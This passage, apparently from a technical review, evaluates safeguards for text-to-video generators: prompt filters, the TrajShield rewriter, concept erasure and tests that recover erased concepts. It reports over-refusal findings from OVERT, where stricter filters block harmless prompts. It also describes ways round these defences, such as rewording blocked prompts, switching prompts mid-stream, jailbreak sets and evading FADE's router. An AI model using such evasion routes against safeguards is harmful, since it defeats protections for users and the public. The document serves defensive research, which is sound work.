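Most of SAFREE's 545 seconds per clip is probably the time needed to generate the video. The model card for *CogVideoX1.5 5B* lists about 550 seconds for a five-second clip on the same processor with no defence. The times for the other methods evidently exclude generation. The slowest output check would add about 1% to those 550 seconds. A prompt filter can save time overall, because the service does not generate videos for the prompts it blocks.

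Liang and colleagues call the cost of training excessive, but 12 hours on one processor is about as long as CogVideoX would take to generate 80 clips at that speed. GPT-4o, at 5.2 seconds per clip, would take the same time to review about 8,400 clips. The 12 hours don't include preparing the data. Generating the 300 harmful clips would have taken roughly another 46 hours, which is still a small expense for a company that runs a video service.

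## What can be done with the prompt before generation?

A service can block a prompt or reword it. Either way, it has to predict what the video will show from the prompt alone, which may leave out most of what will appear.

### Word lists and toxicity scores

A keyword list filters words without regard to their meaning in the sentence. A list that includes "shoot" would block a request for a wedding photo shoot but allow a description of a gunfight that avoids the word. In Liang and colleagues' test on CogVideoX, a keyword list removed only about a fifth of the harmful videos.

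Toxic-BERT scores the whole sentence, but the moderation company Unitary built it and the rest of the Detoxify toolkit for online comments, not video prompts. *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* (Scientific American, 2021), written by three of the company's staff, describes training data drawn from Wikipedia and a commenting service. Human raters had labelled a comment "toxic" if it was rude or disrespectful enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. A video prompt is not addressed to anyone, and it can describe a stabbing calmly without being rude.

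The score can also depend on a single word. The sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.7% for toxicity, but 0.05% without "stupid". According to the model card, *toxic bert*, swearing and insults usually lead to a toxic label whatever the writer's tone or intention. Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *VPO*, found that Detoxify had mislabelled requests in a large collection of real video prompts, so they had a language model check the requests Detoxify had marked unsafe.

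### A language model as the filter

The operator can ask a language model whether the service should refuse a request. The model can judge the meaning of the whole request, including context that a word list ignores. The check is quick. In the streaming study of November 2026, Cao and colleagues used a video language model as the filter, and it took about 0.04 seconds per request.

That filter blocked all but eight of the prompts that named their harm, and none of the ordinary ones. The automatic judge flagged no video from those eight, so on this set the filter prevented all the harm the judge could detect. The set was easy, however, because the researchers built each unsafe prompt around an action from a list of harms and took the harmless prompts from collections of everyday scenes. Many blocked requests pass once someone rewords them (42% did in this study), although the resulting videos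 had far fewer harmful frames on average.

Some streaming systems let the user change the prompt while the video is running, and a filter that checks only the first prompt will miss the change. Cao and colleagues switched the prompt partway through 360 videos. The judge found harm in 33.8% of the videos after an unsafe switch, compared with 5.0% after a harmless one. An operator can catch these changes by filtering every new prompt.

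Stricter filtering also blocks more harmless requests. The best evidence for this comes from image generators. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,600 prompts that look harmful but are not, and 1,785 harmful ones. One harmless prompt asks for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft. Two of the image generators refused it and two accepted it.

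Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared models within each group of harms. Models that responded safely to more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The refusal rate can also depend on how the generator is accessed. In one privacy category, DALL-E 3 refused 91% of the harmless prompts through ChatGPT and 22% through its programming interface. These rates would be much lower for everyday requests, because the researchers had kept prompts that another model tended to refuse.

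### Requests that never name the harm

Cao and colleagues also wrote 509 requests that do not name any harm. They fixed the wording before generating anything and kept every video, so the results do not depend on selecting prompts that worked. The table also includes the 225 ordinary requests for comparison.

| Type of request | Requests | Filter blocked | Video judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
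| Implies an unsafe scene without naming the unsafe part | 150 | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Combines details that are harmless separately | 132 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Starts with an ordinary scene and announces an unspecified change | 97 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Asks for harmless footage in a risky setting | 130 | 20.8% | 23.8% |
| Ordinary request | 225 | 0.0% | 2.7% |

The filter blocked implied requests 64% of the time when they began with a calm opening scene, compared with 24% for requests without one.

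The researchers wrote the first three types with an unsafe aim. Those 379 requests led to about 77 harmful videos (20%), while the 130 harmless requests in risky settings led to about 31 (24%). The writer's aim was therefore a poor guide to whether the video would be harmful. A filter that detected unsafe intent perfectly would have blocked all 379 unsafe requests, including about 300 whose videos turned out harmless, and let through the roughly 31 harmful videos that came from harmless requests.

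The 23.8% figure needs some caution because the 130 requests cover only three risky settings: amateur boxing, a slaughterhouse filmed for a report on the food industry, and a life drawing class. The requests differ in location and camera instructions, but they are much less varied than 130 independent requests would be. Some of the "harm" may also be what the user reasonably expected, such as blood in a slaughterhouse or a nude model in a drawing class. Whether a service should withhold those videos depends on its policy.

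Even so, a filter can only allow or block requests like these. Blocking the whole group would prevent 31 harmful videos and 99 harmless ones. A better filter might find some differences in the wording, but the outcome also depends on the random seed, which isn't in the prompt. The service can do better by changing the prompt to make harm less likely, or by waiting to check the video.

### When the user also supplies an image

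A starting image might supply the people and objects while the text supplies the action, so a text filter checks only part of the request.

*SafeGen-Bench* tests this with 392 pairs. GPT-4 first described scenes that could fit each of ten categories of harm. Matching pictures were taken from image and video collections, and people removed the unsuitable ones. GPT-4 then wrote a prompt for each remaining picture, and people revised it. Violence, discrimination and crime often need two people in the scene, so the pictures for those categories combine people cut out of separate photographs on a shared background.

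One starting image, of a pair of hands next to a knife, can lead to a cookery clip or a video of self-harm, depending on whether the prompt has the hands chop vegetables or turn the knife on their owner. An image filter can't distinguish the two requests because the picture is the same, but a text filter could catch the second because the prompt states the injury. A harder case in the benchmark's paper combines pictures of two presidential candidates with a request to make them hug. The text and the pictures are harmless, but the result is a false video of two real politicians.

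The designers tested Llama Guard, which reads only the text, and LLaVA-Guard, which reads only the image. In seven of the ten categories, these filters failed about 80% of the time. They did best on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the text filter was more effective. The text filter stopped none of the misinformation requests and only 35% of those for self-harm, and two ways of disguising the self-harm prompts reduced that rate to 9% and 13%. Llama Guard's developers made it for conversations with chatbots, so the results do not show how well a filter trained on video prompts would do.

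*ConceptGuard* tests a detector that reads both inputs together. CLIP first converts the image and the text into lists of numbers. The detector then adjusts each list in the light of the other, giving $\mathbf{h}'_{\text{img}}$ and $\mathbf{h}'_{\text{txt}}$, and combines them:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{fused}} = W\,[\,\omega_{\text{img}}\mathbf{h}'_{\text{img}}\,;\ \omega_{\text{txt}}\mathbf{h}'_{\text{txt}}\,]$$

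The weights $\omega_{\text{img}}$ and $\omega_{\text{txt}}$ change with each request, so the detector can rely more on the image when the text is uninformative. The learned matrix $W$ merges the two lists. The detector compares the result with 200 unsafe concepts, such as "shooting", and flags the request if the best match is close enough.

The joint detector helped most when only the image was unsafe. A text-only check was right 50.0% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A text filter plus a separate image check reached 77.3%, a large general-purpose model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) reached 83.7%, and the joint detector reached 94.4%. A simpler version that averaged the two inputs reached 89.4%, so most of the improvement over the separate filters did not require the more elaborate way of combining the inputs.

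However, every harmful pair in these tests contained at least one unsafe input. The tests show that the detector can find an unsafe image beside a harmless sentence, but not that it can recognise the candidates' hug, where the inputs are harmful only in combination.

### Rewriters that already run

A rewriter gives the user a video where a filter would give an error message. A system that already expands short prompts, as Wan's does, can run the rewriter at that step. Cheng, Lyu and colleagues found that rewriting prompts raised a benchmark score for human actions from 80 to 99 out of 100 on the smaller of two CogVideoX models.

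Because the added detail can introduce harm, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues trained a rewriter to make prompts harmless, faithful to the request and helpful to the generator. They started with about 18,000 general prompts and 2,000 related to safety. A language model drafted a new version of each prompt, criticised the draft and corrected any problems. They trained the rewriter on half of these examples.

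For the other half, the researchers compared several rewrites of the same request and trained the rewriter to prefer the better ones. Some comparisons set a flawed prompt against its corrected version. Others favoured the prompt whose video received a higher quality score. The safety feedback came only from the text, so this training can teach the rewriter to remove violence from a prompt but gives no signal when a harmless-looking prompt produces a violent video.

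### How TrajShield rewrites a prompt

Zou and colleagues designed TrajShield, published in May 2026, for prompts whose harm develops over the course of the video. Like Liang and colleagues' T2VShield, TrajShield rewrites prompts, but it first predicts what the video will show. It uses a language model to do this entirely in text, so it needs no training and generates no frames.

First, the language model separates the prompt $\mathcal{P}$ into three parts:

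$$(\mathcal{E},\mathcal{T},\mathcal{I}) = f(\mathcal{P}), \qquad \mathcal{T}=(s_0,s_1,s_2)$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the fixed scene, which includes the people, the place and the visual style. $\mathcal{T}$ is the action, divided into a beginning, a middle and an end. $\mathcal{I}$ is a short statement of what the user wants. If the prompt leaves out part of the action, the model fills in what would plausibly happen.

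In the request about two men arguing in a car park, the scene is the men and the car park. The user's aim, according to Zou and colleagues, is to "depict a tense interpersonal confrontation". The model has to predict how the argument continues.

Next, the model scores each stage from 0 to 1 for three kinds of risk. Content risk, $r_k^{(c)}$, is the harm visible at stage $k$ alone. Transition risk, $r_k^{(t)}$, is the harm in the change from the previous stage, such as an argument turning into a shove. Prospective risk, $r_k^{(p)}$, is the danger that the action will become harmful if it continues. The stage's overall risk is the highest of the three:

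$$r_k=\max\left(r_k^{(c)},\,r_k^{(t)},\,r_k^{(p)}\right)$$

The paper gives no scores for the car-park prompt, so the states and numbers below are only an illustration.

| Stage | Predicted state | Content | Transition | Prospective | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The men shout at each other across a car | 0.1 | None yet | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | They walk round the car and jab fingers at each other | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
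| 2 | One shoves the other | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

TrajShield then finds the earliest stage whose risk exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$t_r=\min\{k : r_k>\tau\}$$

With a threshold of 0.6, stages 1 and 2 are both too risky, so $t_r=1$. If the system used only the content scores, it would not react until the shove. An average would also miss stage 1, because the mean of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.5, whereas the maximum flags a stage when any one score is high enough.

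The language model now states what has to change, in this case that the men must not touch each other. It keeps the scene and everything before the risky stage, so that

$$s_k^{*}=s_k \quad \text{for } k<t_r$$

where $s_k^{*}$ is stage $k$ in the new version. It replaces the later stages with something as close to the original as safety allows. Here, the men could keep shouting from opposite sides of the car until one throws up his hands and walks away. The system combines the scene and the new action into an ordinary prompt and sends that to the generator. If no stage exceeds the threshold, it sends the original prompt unchanged.

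Under the definition of prospective risk, a strict scorer could also give stage 0 a score of 0.8 if the model already predicts that the argument will end in a shove. Then $t_r=0$, there is no earlier stage to preserve, and TrajShield rewrites the whole action. Keeping the edit minimal therefore depends on the language model giving lower scores to harm that is further away. With only three stages, a small difference in one score can determine whether the original opening is kept.

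### How well it worked

Zou and colleagues tested TrajShield on six commercial models with 700 plainly worded harmful prompts from Miao and colleagues' benchmark, 50 from each of its 14 categories. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the prompts, and GPT-4o was the main judge. TrajShield reduced the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 70.2% to 17.8%. The rates without TrajShield already reflect any safeguards the companies had in place.

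The researchers also compared TrajShield with other defences that act on the prompt, for three of the models. "Plain rewriting" means asking a language model to make the prompt safe while keeping its intent, without the predicted stages.

| Defence | ASR, Pixverse 5.5 | ASR, Veo 3.1 | ASR, Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.00% | 70.29% | 90.71% |
| Keyword list | 62.34% | 58.71% | 82.43% |
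| Toxic-BERT | 45.86% | 34.57% | 68.29% |
| Plain rewriting | 31.29% | 42.18% | 51.57% |
| TrajShield | 15.64% | 16.00% | 20.86% |

On the other three models, the ASR fell from 68.9% to 18.1% for Hailuo 2.3, from 51.4% to 17.6% for Kling 2.1, and from 69.9% to 18.3% for Seedance 1.5 Pro.

The comparison with plain rewriting is the most useful, because both methods use a language model to change the prompt. TrajShield left about half as many harmful videos as plain rewriting did on Pixverse, and well under half as many on Veo and Sora. The advantage could come from predicting the stages, from more detailed instructions, or from both.

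The Toxic-BERT figures are less reliable because they are hard to reconcile. On Sora, 68.3% of prompts still produced a harmful video with the filter on, so the filter can't have blocked more than 31.7% of them. Yet on Veo, where it should have blocked the same prompts, it lowered the ASR by 35.7 points. Random variation between runs might explain the difference, or the setup may have differed between models.

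The ASR with TrajShield was between 15% and 21% on every model, even though the starting rates differed widely. Most of the remaining harm appears to be real, rather than the result of a judge wrongly flagging harmless videos. Three people also rated the videos from Pixverse, Veo and Sora, and their majority verdicts gave rates of 16.2%, 15.7% and 19.4%.

In a few categories, TrajShield had little harm to remove and made no improvement. For copyright, the ASR rose from 12% to 14% on both Kling and Veo, a difference of one video in 50. On Kling, the ASR for "dynamic variation", in which something changes into an offensive form, stayed at 20%.

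TrajShield did at least as well on harm that develops over time as on other kinds. Averaged over the six models, the ASR fell from 66.6% to 14.3% in the three time-based categories and from 71.2% to 18.7% in the other eleven. But all 700 prompts come from a benchmark of harmful requests, so the results do not show how often TrajShield keeps an ordinary request, like the one about the car park, from producing a violent video. The boxing and slaughterhouse requests in the streaming study would be a more direct test.

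Two further tests used different prompts. With four jailbreak methods that predate TrajShield, the ASR under the defence was between about 6% and 21%. On 50 harmful descriptions from *SafeWatch*, the defence reduced the ASR from between 20% and 48% to below 6% on every model, and to zero on Veo and Sora. Because this test used only 50 prompts, the true rate for those two models could still be about 7%.

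### Which parts matter

The researchers removed each part of TrajShield in turn and repeated the test on Kling. For disturbing content, the full system had an ASR of 18%. The rate rose to 48% without the separation of scene and action, 70% without the risk scores, and 78% without the final rewriting step. Kling's rate with no added defence was 74%, so TrajShield gave almost no protection in that category without the risk scores or the rewriting step.

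In some categories, removing the final step made Kling less safe than it was with no defence. The ASR for violence was 68%, compared with 56% for Kling alone. For "sequential action", in which the harm lies in the movement, it was 64% compared with 28%. Zou and colleagues don't discuss this, but one possible reason is that the reduced system passed on its own description of the predicted events, which would spell out harm that the user's prompt had left vague. If this is right, an operator should check the final prompt before sending it to the generator, because a failed rewrite could do more harm than no rewrite.

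The choice of language model made less difference overall than Zou and colleagues suggest. They tested five on Kling, and the average ASR ranged from 16.4% with GPT-4o to 19.9% with Kimi K2. Results for individual categories varied much more. For gore, the ASR was 16% with Kimi K2 and 42% with Grok 4 Fast, while for public figures it was 18% with Kimi K2 and 2% with Grok 4 Fast. Each category figure comes from 50 prompts, so some of the variation is chance, but an operator who cares most about one kind of harm should test several models on it.

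### What rewriting leaves unsolved

Three stages may be enough for a clip of a few seconds. A longer video can contain several turns of events, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that three stages may miss some of them. More stages would capture more detail, but the language model would have to predict further ahead, with each prediction building on the one before. The generator may also produce different events from those the language model predicted.

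Rewriting also changes what people asked for. A film-maker who wants a staged fight may get a shouting match, and unless the service explains the change, the video will look as if the generator failed to follow the prompt. For image generators, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that rewriting could reduce unnecessary refusals but often altered the meaning of the request.

Zou and colleagues checked for this with 300 descriptions of everyday activities. On Pixverse and Sora, the match between prompt and video barely changed. On Veo it fell slightly, from 0.717 to 0.701. But such prompts are unlikely to trigger a rewrite, and the researchers do not report how many of the 300 TrajShield altered. TrajShield might still change many harmless prompts about boxing, surgery or war, even if it leaves nearly all ordinary ones unchanged.

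About one in six of the harmful prompts still led to a harmful video. This could happen because the language model failed to make the prompt safe, or because the prompt was safe and the generator added the harm. The test results do not separate the two causes. A better language model could make more of the prompts safe, but the operator would have to change the generator or check its output to address harm that the generator adds.

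## Can harmful concepts be removed from the model's weights?

If a model turns a safe prompt into a harmful clip, one remedy is to change the model. Concept erasure, also called unlearning, edits or trains a model to stop it from generating a chosen object, person, style or act, whatever the prompt, while leaving its other abilities intact. Erasure is especially attractive for open-weight models, because the edit stays in the weights that people download.

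Developers have two main ways to remove a harmful concept from a model's weights. They can train the model away from its own prediction for the concept, or they can calculate new weights directly.

### Training the model away from its own prediction

Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *T2VUnlearning*, adapted a method called ESD from image generators. It needs no collection of harmful videos, because the original model supplies the training signal. Starting from a noisy latent $x_t$ at step $t$, the original model makes one prediction with the concept $c$ in the prompt and another with no prompt. The difference between the two is the concept's influence, and the training target lies in the opposite direction:

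$$v_{\text{neg}} = v_\theta(x_t,t) - \eta\,\big(v_\theta(x_t,c,t) - v_\theta(x_t,t)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. Suppose that one number in the prediction is 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "parachute". With $\eta=1$ the target is $0.2-0.3=-0.1$, and with $\eta=3$ it is $-0.7$. The researchers then train a new set of weights, $\theta'$, to produce that target when the prompt contains the concept:

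$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_{\text{neg}} - v_{\theta'}(x_t,c,t)\big\rVert^2$$

This loss can't go below zero, so training has a definite end point. The unlearning method that ruined CogVideoX in Liang and colleagues' comparison used a loss with no lower limit, which kept falling as the model's errors grew.

Ye and colleagues made three additions. They had a language model write long, varied prompts for training, because a model that had unlearned "beagle dog" still drew a beagle when the prompt added a grassy lawn. They penalised changes outside the part of the picture linked to the concept. They also trained the model to keep a closely related concept, such as "person" when the target was nudity.

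The next table shows how each addition affects HunyuanVideo, an open-weight model from Tencent. The last column is a benchmark score for how well the model generates ordinary objects on request.

| Version | Frames with nudity | Ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.1% | 88.6 |
| Full method, strength 3 | 12.7% | 87.0 |
| Full method, strength 7 | 1.2% | 73.5 |
| Strength 3, without varied prompts | 50.7% | 86.2 |
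| Strength 3, without the limit on location | 0.5% | 81.8 |
| Strength 3, without the related concept | 8.4% | 68.4 |

Stronger erasure does more damage to the model's other abilities. When researchers erased ten object classes from CogVideoX-2B, one at a time, a classifier's accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.4% to 7.6%, but its average accuracy on the other nine also fell, to 54.0%.

### Calculating the new weights

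Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, edit the weights without any training. They write five pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept and record the hidden states for each pair at a chosen layer. The average difference between the unsafe states $u_i$ and the safe states $s_i$ is the refusal vector:

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i - s_i)$$

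To remove the concept from a new hidden state $x$, they subtract the part of $x$ that lies along $r$. If $x$ were just the two numbers $(3, 4)$ and $r$ pointed along the first, full removal would leave $(0, 4)$. The next layer multiplies $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, so they can build the subtraction into that matrix once and for all:

$$\tilde{W} = W\left(I - \lambda\,\frac{r\,r^{\top}}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\right)$$

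where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The edited model runs as fast as before.

However, $r$ may also contain harmless features that often accompany the concept. For instance, the direction for pornography can overlap with the direction for "woman". The full method therefore compares the unsafe prompts with neutral ones and keeps only directions that stand out in the unsafe set. On a pornography test, the simple vector cut the share of unsafe videos from 44.7% to 18.0%, and the full method cut it to 13.4%.

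Open-Sora's average across five categories from Miao and colleagues' benchmark fell from 48.9% to 12.6%, with almost no change in FVD. The average for ZeroScope, an older model, fell from 68.1% to 9.9% across five *SafeSora* categories.

### How FADE combines the two

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, aim to erase many concepts from one model. Their method, the most elaborate of the group, is a direct calculation followed by training.

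The first stage changes the point at which words enter the picture. In Wan's cross-attention, each word has a key, which determines how strongly a patch of the picture draws on that word, and a value, which is what the word contributes. Two weight matrices in each block produce the keys and values. FADE replaces each matrix $W$ with the solution to

$$W_e=\arg\min_{W'}\Big[s_e\sum_i\lVert W'c_i-Wc_i^{*}\rVert^2+s_p\sum_j\lVert W'p_j-Wp_j\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W'-W\rVert^2\Big]$$

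The first term makes each unwanted concept $c_i$ produce the output that a chosen substitute $c_i^{*}$ used to produce. The second keeps the output unchanged for protected phrases $p_j$, and the third keeps the new matrix close to the old one. The problem has an exact solution, which takes about a minute to compute for all the concepts together.

The third term makes the redirection incomplete. With Li and colleagues' settings ($s_e=1$, $\lambda=0.5$), a single concept whose embedding has length 1 would move two-thirds of the way to its substitute, and one with a longer embedding would move further.

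Li and colleagues made two changes for video. They average each $c_i$ over the concept's name and four phrases that describe it in motion, such as "parachute drifting". They also apply the edit at full strength only while the video's layout forms, then fade it to 20% as the fine texture appears. On its own, this stage leaves the concepts largely visible.

The second stage trains an adapter for each concept, a small set of extra weights that adds a correction to a layer's output. For an input $x$ in frame $f$ at denoising step $t$, the correction is

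$$\Delta W_c(f,t)\,x = B_0D_0\,x + B_1\big(\phi_c(f,t)\odot D_1x\big)$$

The first part is the same in every frame. The second varies, because $\phi_c$ is a tiny network of 290 parameters that turns this part of the correction up or down according to the frame and the step. Training combines four aims:

- Push the prediction away from the concept by negative guidance, starting from the model that the first stage produced.
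- Penalise the three worst frames out of five in the latent, so that a good average can't hide a bad moment.
- Leave the prediction unchanged for neutral prompts and for prompts about the other erased concepts.
- Keep the correction from jumping between neighbouring frames, which would cause flicker.

A router then decides which adapters to use. It compares every token of the prompt (a word or part of one) with every token of the concept's name and takes the closest match, $\text{sim}(p,c)$. The adapter's strength is

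$$g_c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{sim}(p,c)-\tau_c}{T_c}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For "parachute", the threshold $\tau_c$ is 0.398 and $T_c$ is 0.020. A closest match of 0.45 gives a strength of 0.93. A match of 0.33 gives 0.03, and FADE switches off any adapter below 0.05. Mistakes happen when a name contains a common word, so "an English garden" may switch on the adapter for the English springer, a breed of dog.

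This design weakens the claim that FADE removes concepts from the weights. The adapters are separate from the main model, and the system has to keep the original key and value matrices to blend them back in during later steps. Anyone with all the files can therefore restore the unedited model. This makes FADE better suited to a company that runs its own service than to a public release of weights.

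### Erasing 16 concepts at once

Li and colleagues erased ten classes of object, five painters' styles and nudity from the smallest Wan2.1 model. A classifier then scored each frame for the presence of the object in the prompt. Earlier studies average such scores over the clip, which can hide a concept that returns for a moment. Li and colleagues therefore define a reactivation gap:

$$\text{Gap} = \max_f s_f - \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}s_f$$

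where $s_f$ is the score for frame $f$ and $F$ is the number of frames. Take a clip of ten frames, nine of which score 0.02 while one scores 0.82. The mean is 0.10, the peak is 0.82 and the gap is 0.72. A clip that scores 0.10 in every frame has the same mean and a gap of zero. But a clip that shows a parachute clearly throughout also has a gap of zero, so the gap is only useful alongside the mean.

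Removing the part of FADE that varies by frame improved its mean slightly, from 4.9% to 4.2%, but increased its gap from 2.7 to 8.5 percentage points. The average peak, which is the mean plus the gap, therefore rose from 7.6% to 12.7%.

The main comparison uses the mean and covers nine of the ten objects. It excludes the tench because this version of Wan generates a duck when prompted for one.

| Method | Changes weights | Object present | FVD |
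|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 77.8% | 147.3 |
| T2VUnlearning | Yes | 65.7% | 215.8 |
| Refusal vector | Yes | 60.1% | 184.9 |
| SAFREE | No | 52.6% | 213.1 |
| VideoEraser | No | 15.5% | 203.4 |
| FADE | Yes, plus adapters | 4.9% | 158.8 |

VideoEraser, a 2025 method by Naen Xu and colleagues, adjusts some of the prompt's embeddings and steers the noise removal away from the concept. It came second in the table without changing any weights, so the results give little evidence that weight edits are generally stronger. Scores from a language model that accepts images and from a panel of people who did not know which method made each clip were both about 5% for FADE and about 15% for VideoEraser.

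T2VUnlearning did far worse here than in its own paper. In a separate study on CogVideoX-2B, it cut recognition of the same kinds of object from 56.2% to 7.4%. The most likely reasons for the gap are that the generator was different and that the method had to erase everything at once, which Ye and colleagues did not design it to do. Facchiano and colleagues built the refusal vector for a model with separate layers for text and video, which Wan does not have. The table is good evidence that these methods do not carry over easily to Wan, but weaker evidence of how well they work in the settings their developers tuned them for.

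FADE only slightly reduced the quality of ordinary videos. The average of five quality scores fell from 84.97 to 84.22, while VideoEraser lowered it to 82.19. Using separate adapters seems to help preserve quality. When Li and colleagues trained one shared adapter on all 16 concepts, the objects almost disappeared (1.8%), but FVD rose to 729 because the model had lost much of its general ability.

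The method also worked on larger and more complex requests. With 30 celebrities erased, a face detector recognised 6.4% of them, down from 88.6%, while recognition of ten others fell only from 90.8% to 86.1%. When a prompt named two erased objects, each appeared 4.0% of the time on average.

Results for harmful content were less complete than those for churches and golf balls:

| Frames flagged | Unedited | VideoEraser | FADE |
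|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 84% | 42% | 19% |
| Violence | 68% | 35% | 16% |
| Hate | 73% | 38% | 17% |

Four existing sets of jailbreaks for nudity succeeded 52% to 93% of the time on the unedited model, 7% to 32% against FADE and 12% to 42% against VideoEraser. FADE's router is an obvious weakness that none of them targets. If an attacker finds wording that conveys a concept without resembling its name, the adapter stays off and only FADE's first stage remains as a defense.

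Li and colleagues repeated the object test on three more models with the same training settings. Across all four, FADE reduced the objects' presence by 87% to 94%. FVD rose by about 8% on the two small models, 14% on the larger Wan2.1 and 17% on HunyuanVideo-1.5. Each model needed its own edit and adapters, with about four hours of training per concept.

### Why acts are harder to erase than objects

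A kick is a change in a person over time, unlike a golf ball, which occupies one part of the frame and looks much the same from one frame to the next. To erase the kick but keep the person, a developer has to find something in the network that is specific to the kick.

Even concepts that don't involve motion differ in where they are easiest to isolate. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared the layers of the text encoder. At some layers, the hidden states for prompts with and without a concept form distinct groups, and at others they overlap. The best layer was different for parachutes and nudity, and intervening at the wrong layer left more of the concept in the video.

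CLEAR splits the hidden states into many separate features. It chooses the layer where features specific to the concept are strongest relative to features the concept shares with related prompts. During generation, it subtracts the specific features at that layer. On Wan2.2-5B, CLEAR reduced the share of frames showing a French horn from 70.4% to 7.8%, while the best earlier method reduced it to 26.8%. CLEAR does not change the generator's weights, but its results suggest that editing weights at the same layers for every concept, as the refusal vector method does, will work better for some concepts than others.

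Removing an act also raises the question of whether the prompt's words carry the concept at all. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, blanked out the verb's embedding in prompts for six violent acts on Wan2.1. A score for the presence of the act fell by 1.53 for pushing and 0.72 for kicking, but didn't fall for punching. Some of the motion may come from the other words in the prompt. They also suppressed the signal that marks each frame's place in time, which stopped the target act and every other movement in the video, including the camera's.

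They then fine-tuned the cross-attention weights with ESD, the method that T2VUnlearning builds on. The training loss fell by about 97% for all six acts, so by that measure the erasure had nearly succeeded. But the score for the act rose for three of the six and fell by only 0.23 on average, whereas blanking out the verb had lowered it by 0.70.

Liu and Zhang suggest that a remnant of the concept survives the edit and the generator then amplifies it. During generation, the system multiplies the prompt's effect on each prediction, by a factor of five in Li and colleagues' tests on Wan, which would make any remnant more visible. But it amplifies the original signal by the same factor, so the remnant is still the same fraction of it. The argument therefore doesn't explain why more of the concept should survive for a punch than for a parachute.

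On 20 acts, T2VUnlearning lowered the score by 0.50 on average and ESD by 0.33. Two methods that intervene while the model runs lowered it more, VideoEraser by 1.09 and Liu and Zhang's own method, MUTE, by 1.24. But much of any measured drop may reflect disruption to the video. In a test on five acts, replacing MUTE's correction with a random one of the same size still lowered the score by 1.19, compared with 1.84 for the real one.

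Disruption matters even when erasure works. Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO*, measured how closely an edited HunyuanVideo's output resembled the original model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are their averages for nudity:

| Method | Unsafe videos | Similarity to the original scene |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | – |
| ESD | 1.8% | 0.20 |
| FOMO | 19.5% | 0.65 |
| T2VUnlearning | 23.0% | 0.39 |
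| SAFREE | 26.1% | 0.50 |

ESD removed nearly all the nudity, but also most of the scene. FOMO trains the model to treat an unsafe prompt like a safe counterpart only in the region where the concept appears, and keeps the rest close to the original. Protecting the rest made removal less effective on one set of prompts, where the unsafe rate was 26% with the protection and 4% without it.

To remove actions, FOMO changes only the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) whose output differs most from frame to frame. It pairs movements with replacements, such as a friendly conversation for fighting. Across six movements, the share of videos showing the targeted movement fell from 96.7% to 12.5%. Running still appeared in 20% of videos, and fighting in none.

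This is the best evidence so far that training can erase an act, but the test was small. The percentages are consistent with 20 videos per movement. If so, the true rate for fighting could still be about 14%. Fighting was the only violent act among the six movements, which included walking, dancing and sticking out the tongue.

### Is the concept gone or only suppressed?

A concept can remain in a model's weights even when it no longer appears in the output. *PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, March 2026) tested for this by taking a model with a concept erased, leaving its weights unchanged and searching for an input that would bring the concept back. It compared the original model, the erased model under ordinary prompts and the erased model after the search. The figures below give the share of frames with nudity.

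| Model | Original | SAFREE, before and after | T2VUnlearning, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.1% | 35.2% → 56.2% | 19.6% → 28.9% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56.1% | 38.5% → 58.3% | 11.1% → 12.4% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 67.3% | 45.8% → 51.7% | 18.6% → 31.3% |

SAFREE doesn't change the model's weights, so the concept was still there, as expected. On both CogVideoX models, the search completely reversed SAFREE's effect. It reversed less of T2VUnlearning's effect, recovering about a quarter of what that method had removed on CogVideoX-2B and Wan2.2, and about 3% on CogVideoX-5B. The 3% recovery is small enough to be chance, since the experiments used a single seed.

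Xie and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress concepts rather than remove them. The evidence is fairly strong for nudity but mixed for other concepts. For objects erased with T2VUnlearning, the classifier's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 10.3% after the search, but people rated the objects as less recognisable. Ratings for erased celebrities also fell. Accuracy stayed at 0% for two objects, the chain saw and the garbage truck.

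Even a complete failure to recover a concept would not prove that it had been removed. On the same erased CogVideoX-2B, an older search method raised the nudity rate by less than one percentage point, while the new search raised it by nine. A tester who used only the older method might have concluded that the erasure had worked, and a better search than the new one might raise the rate further.

The researchers also report that suppressed concepts can return gradually during a clip. With the two weaker methods, SAFREE and a plain negative prompt, a parachute flickered in and out of view, much like the failure that the reactivation gap measures. For nudity, they describe a steady rise across frames, but the average score varied by only about one percentage point.

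The search requires direct access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed service don't have. The practical risk is therefore to open-weight models, where erasure was supposed to be most useful.

### Harm that is not on the list

All of these methods start from a named concept, so someone has to foresee the harm, describe it and supply prompts for it. The largest set of concepts that Li and colleagues tried consisted of 30 celebrities.

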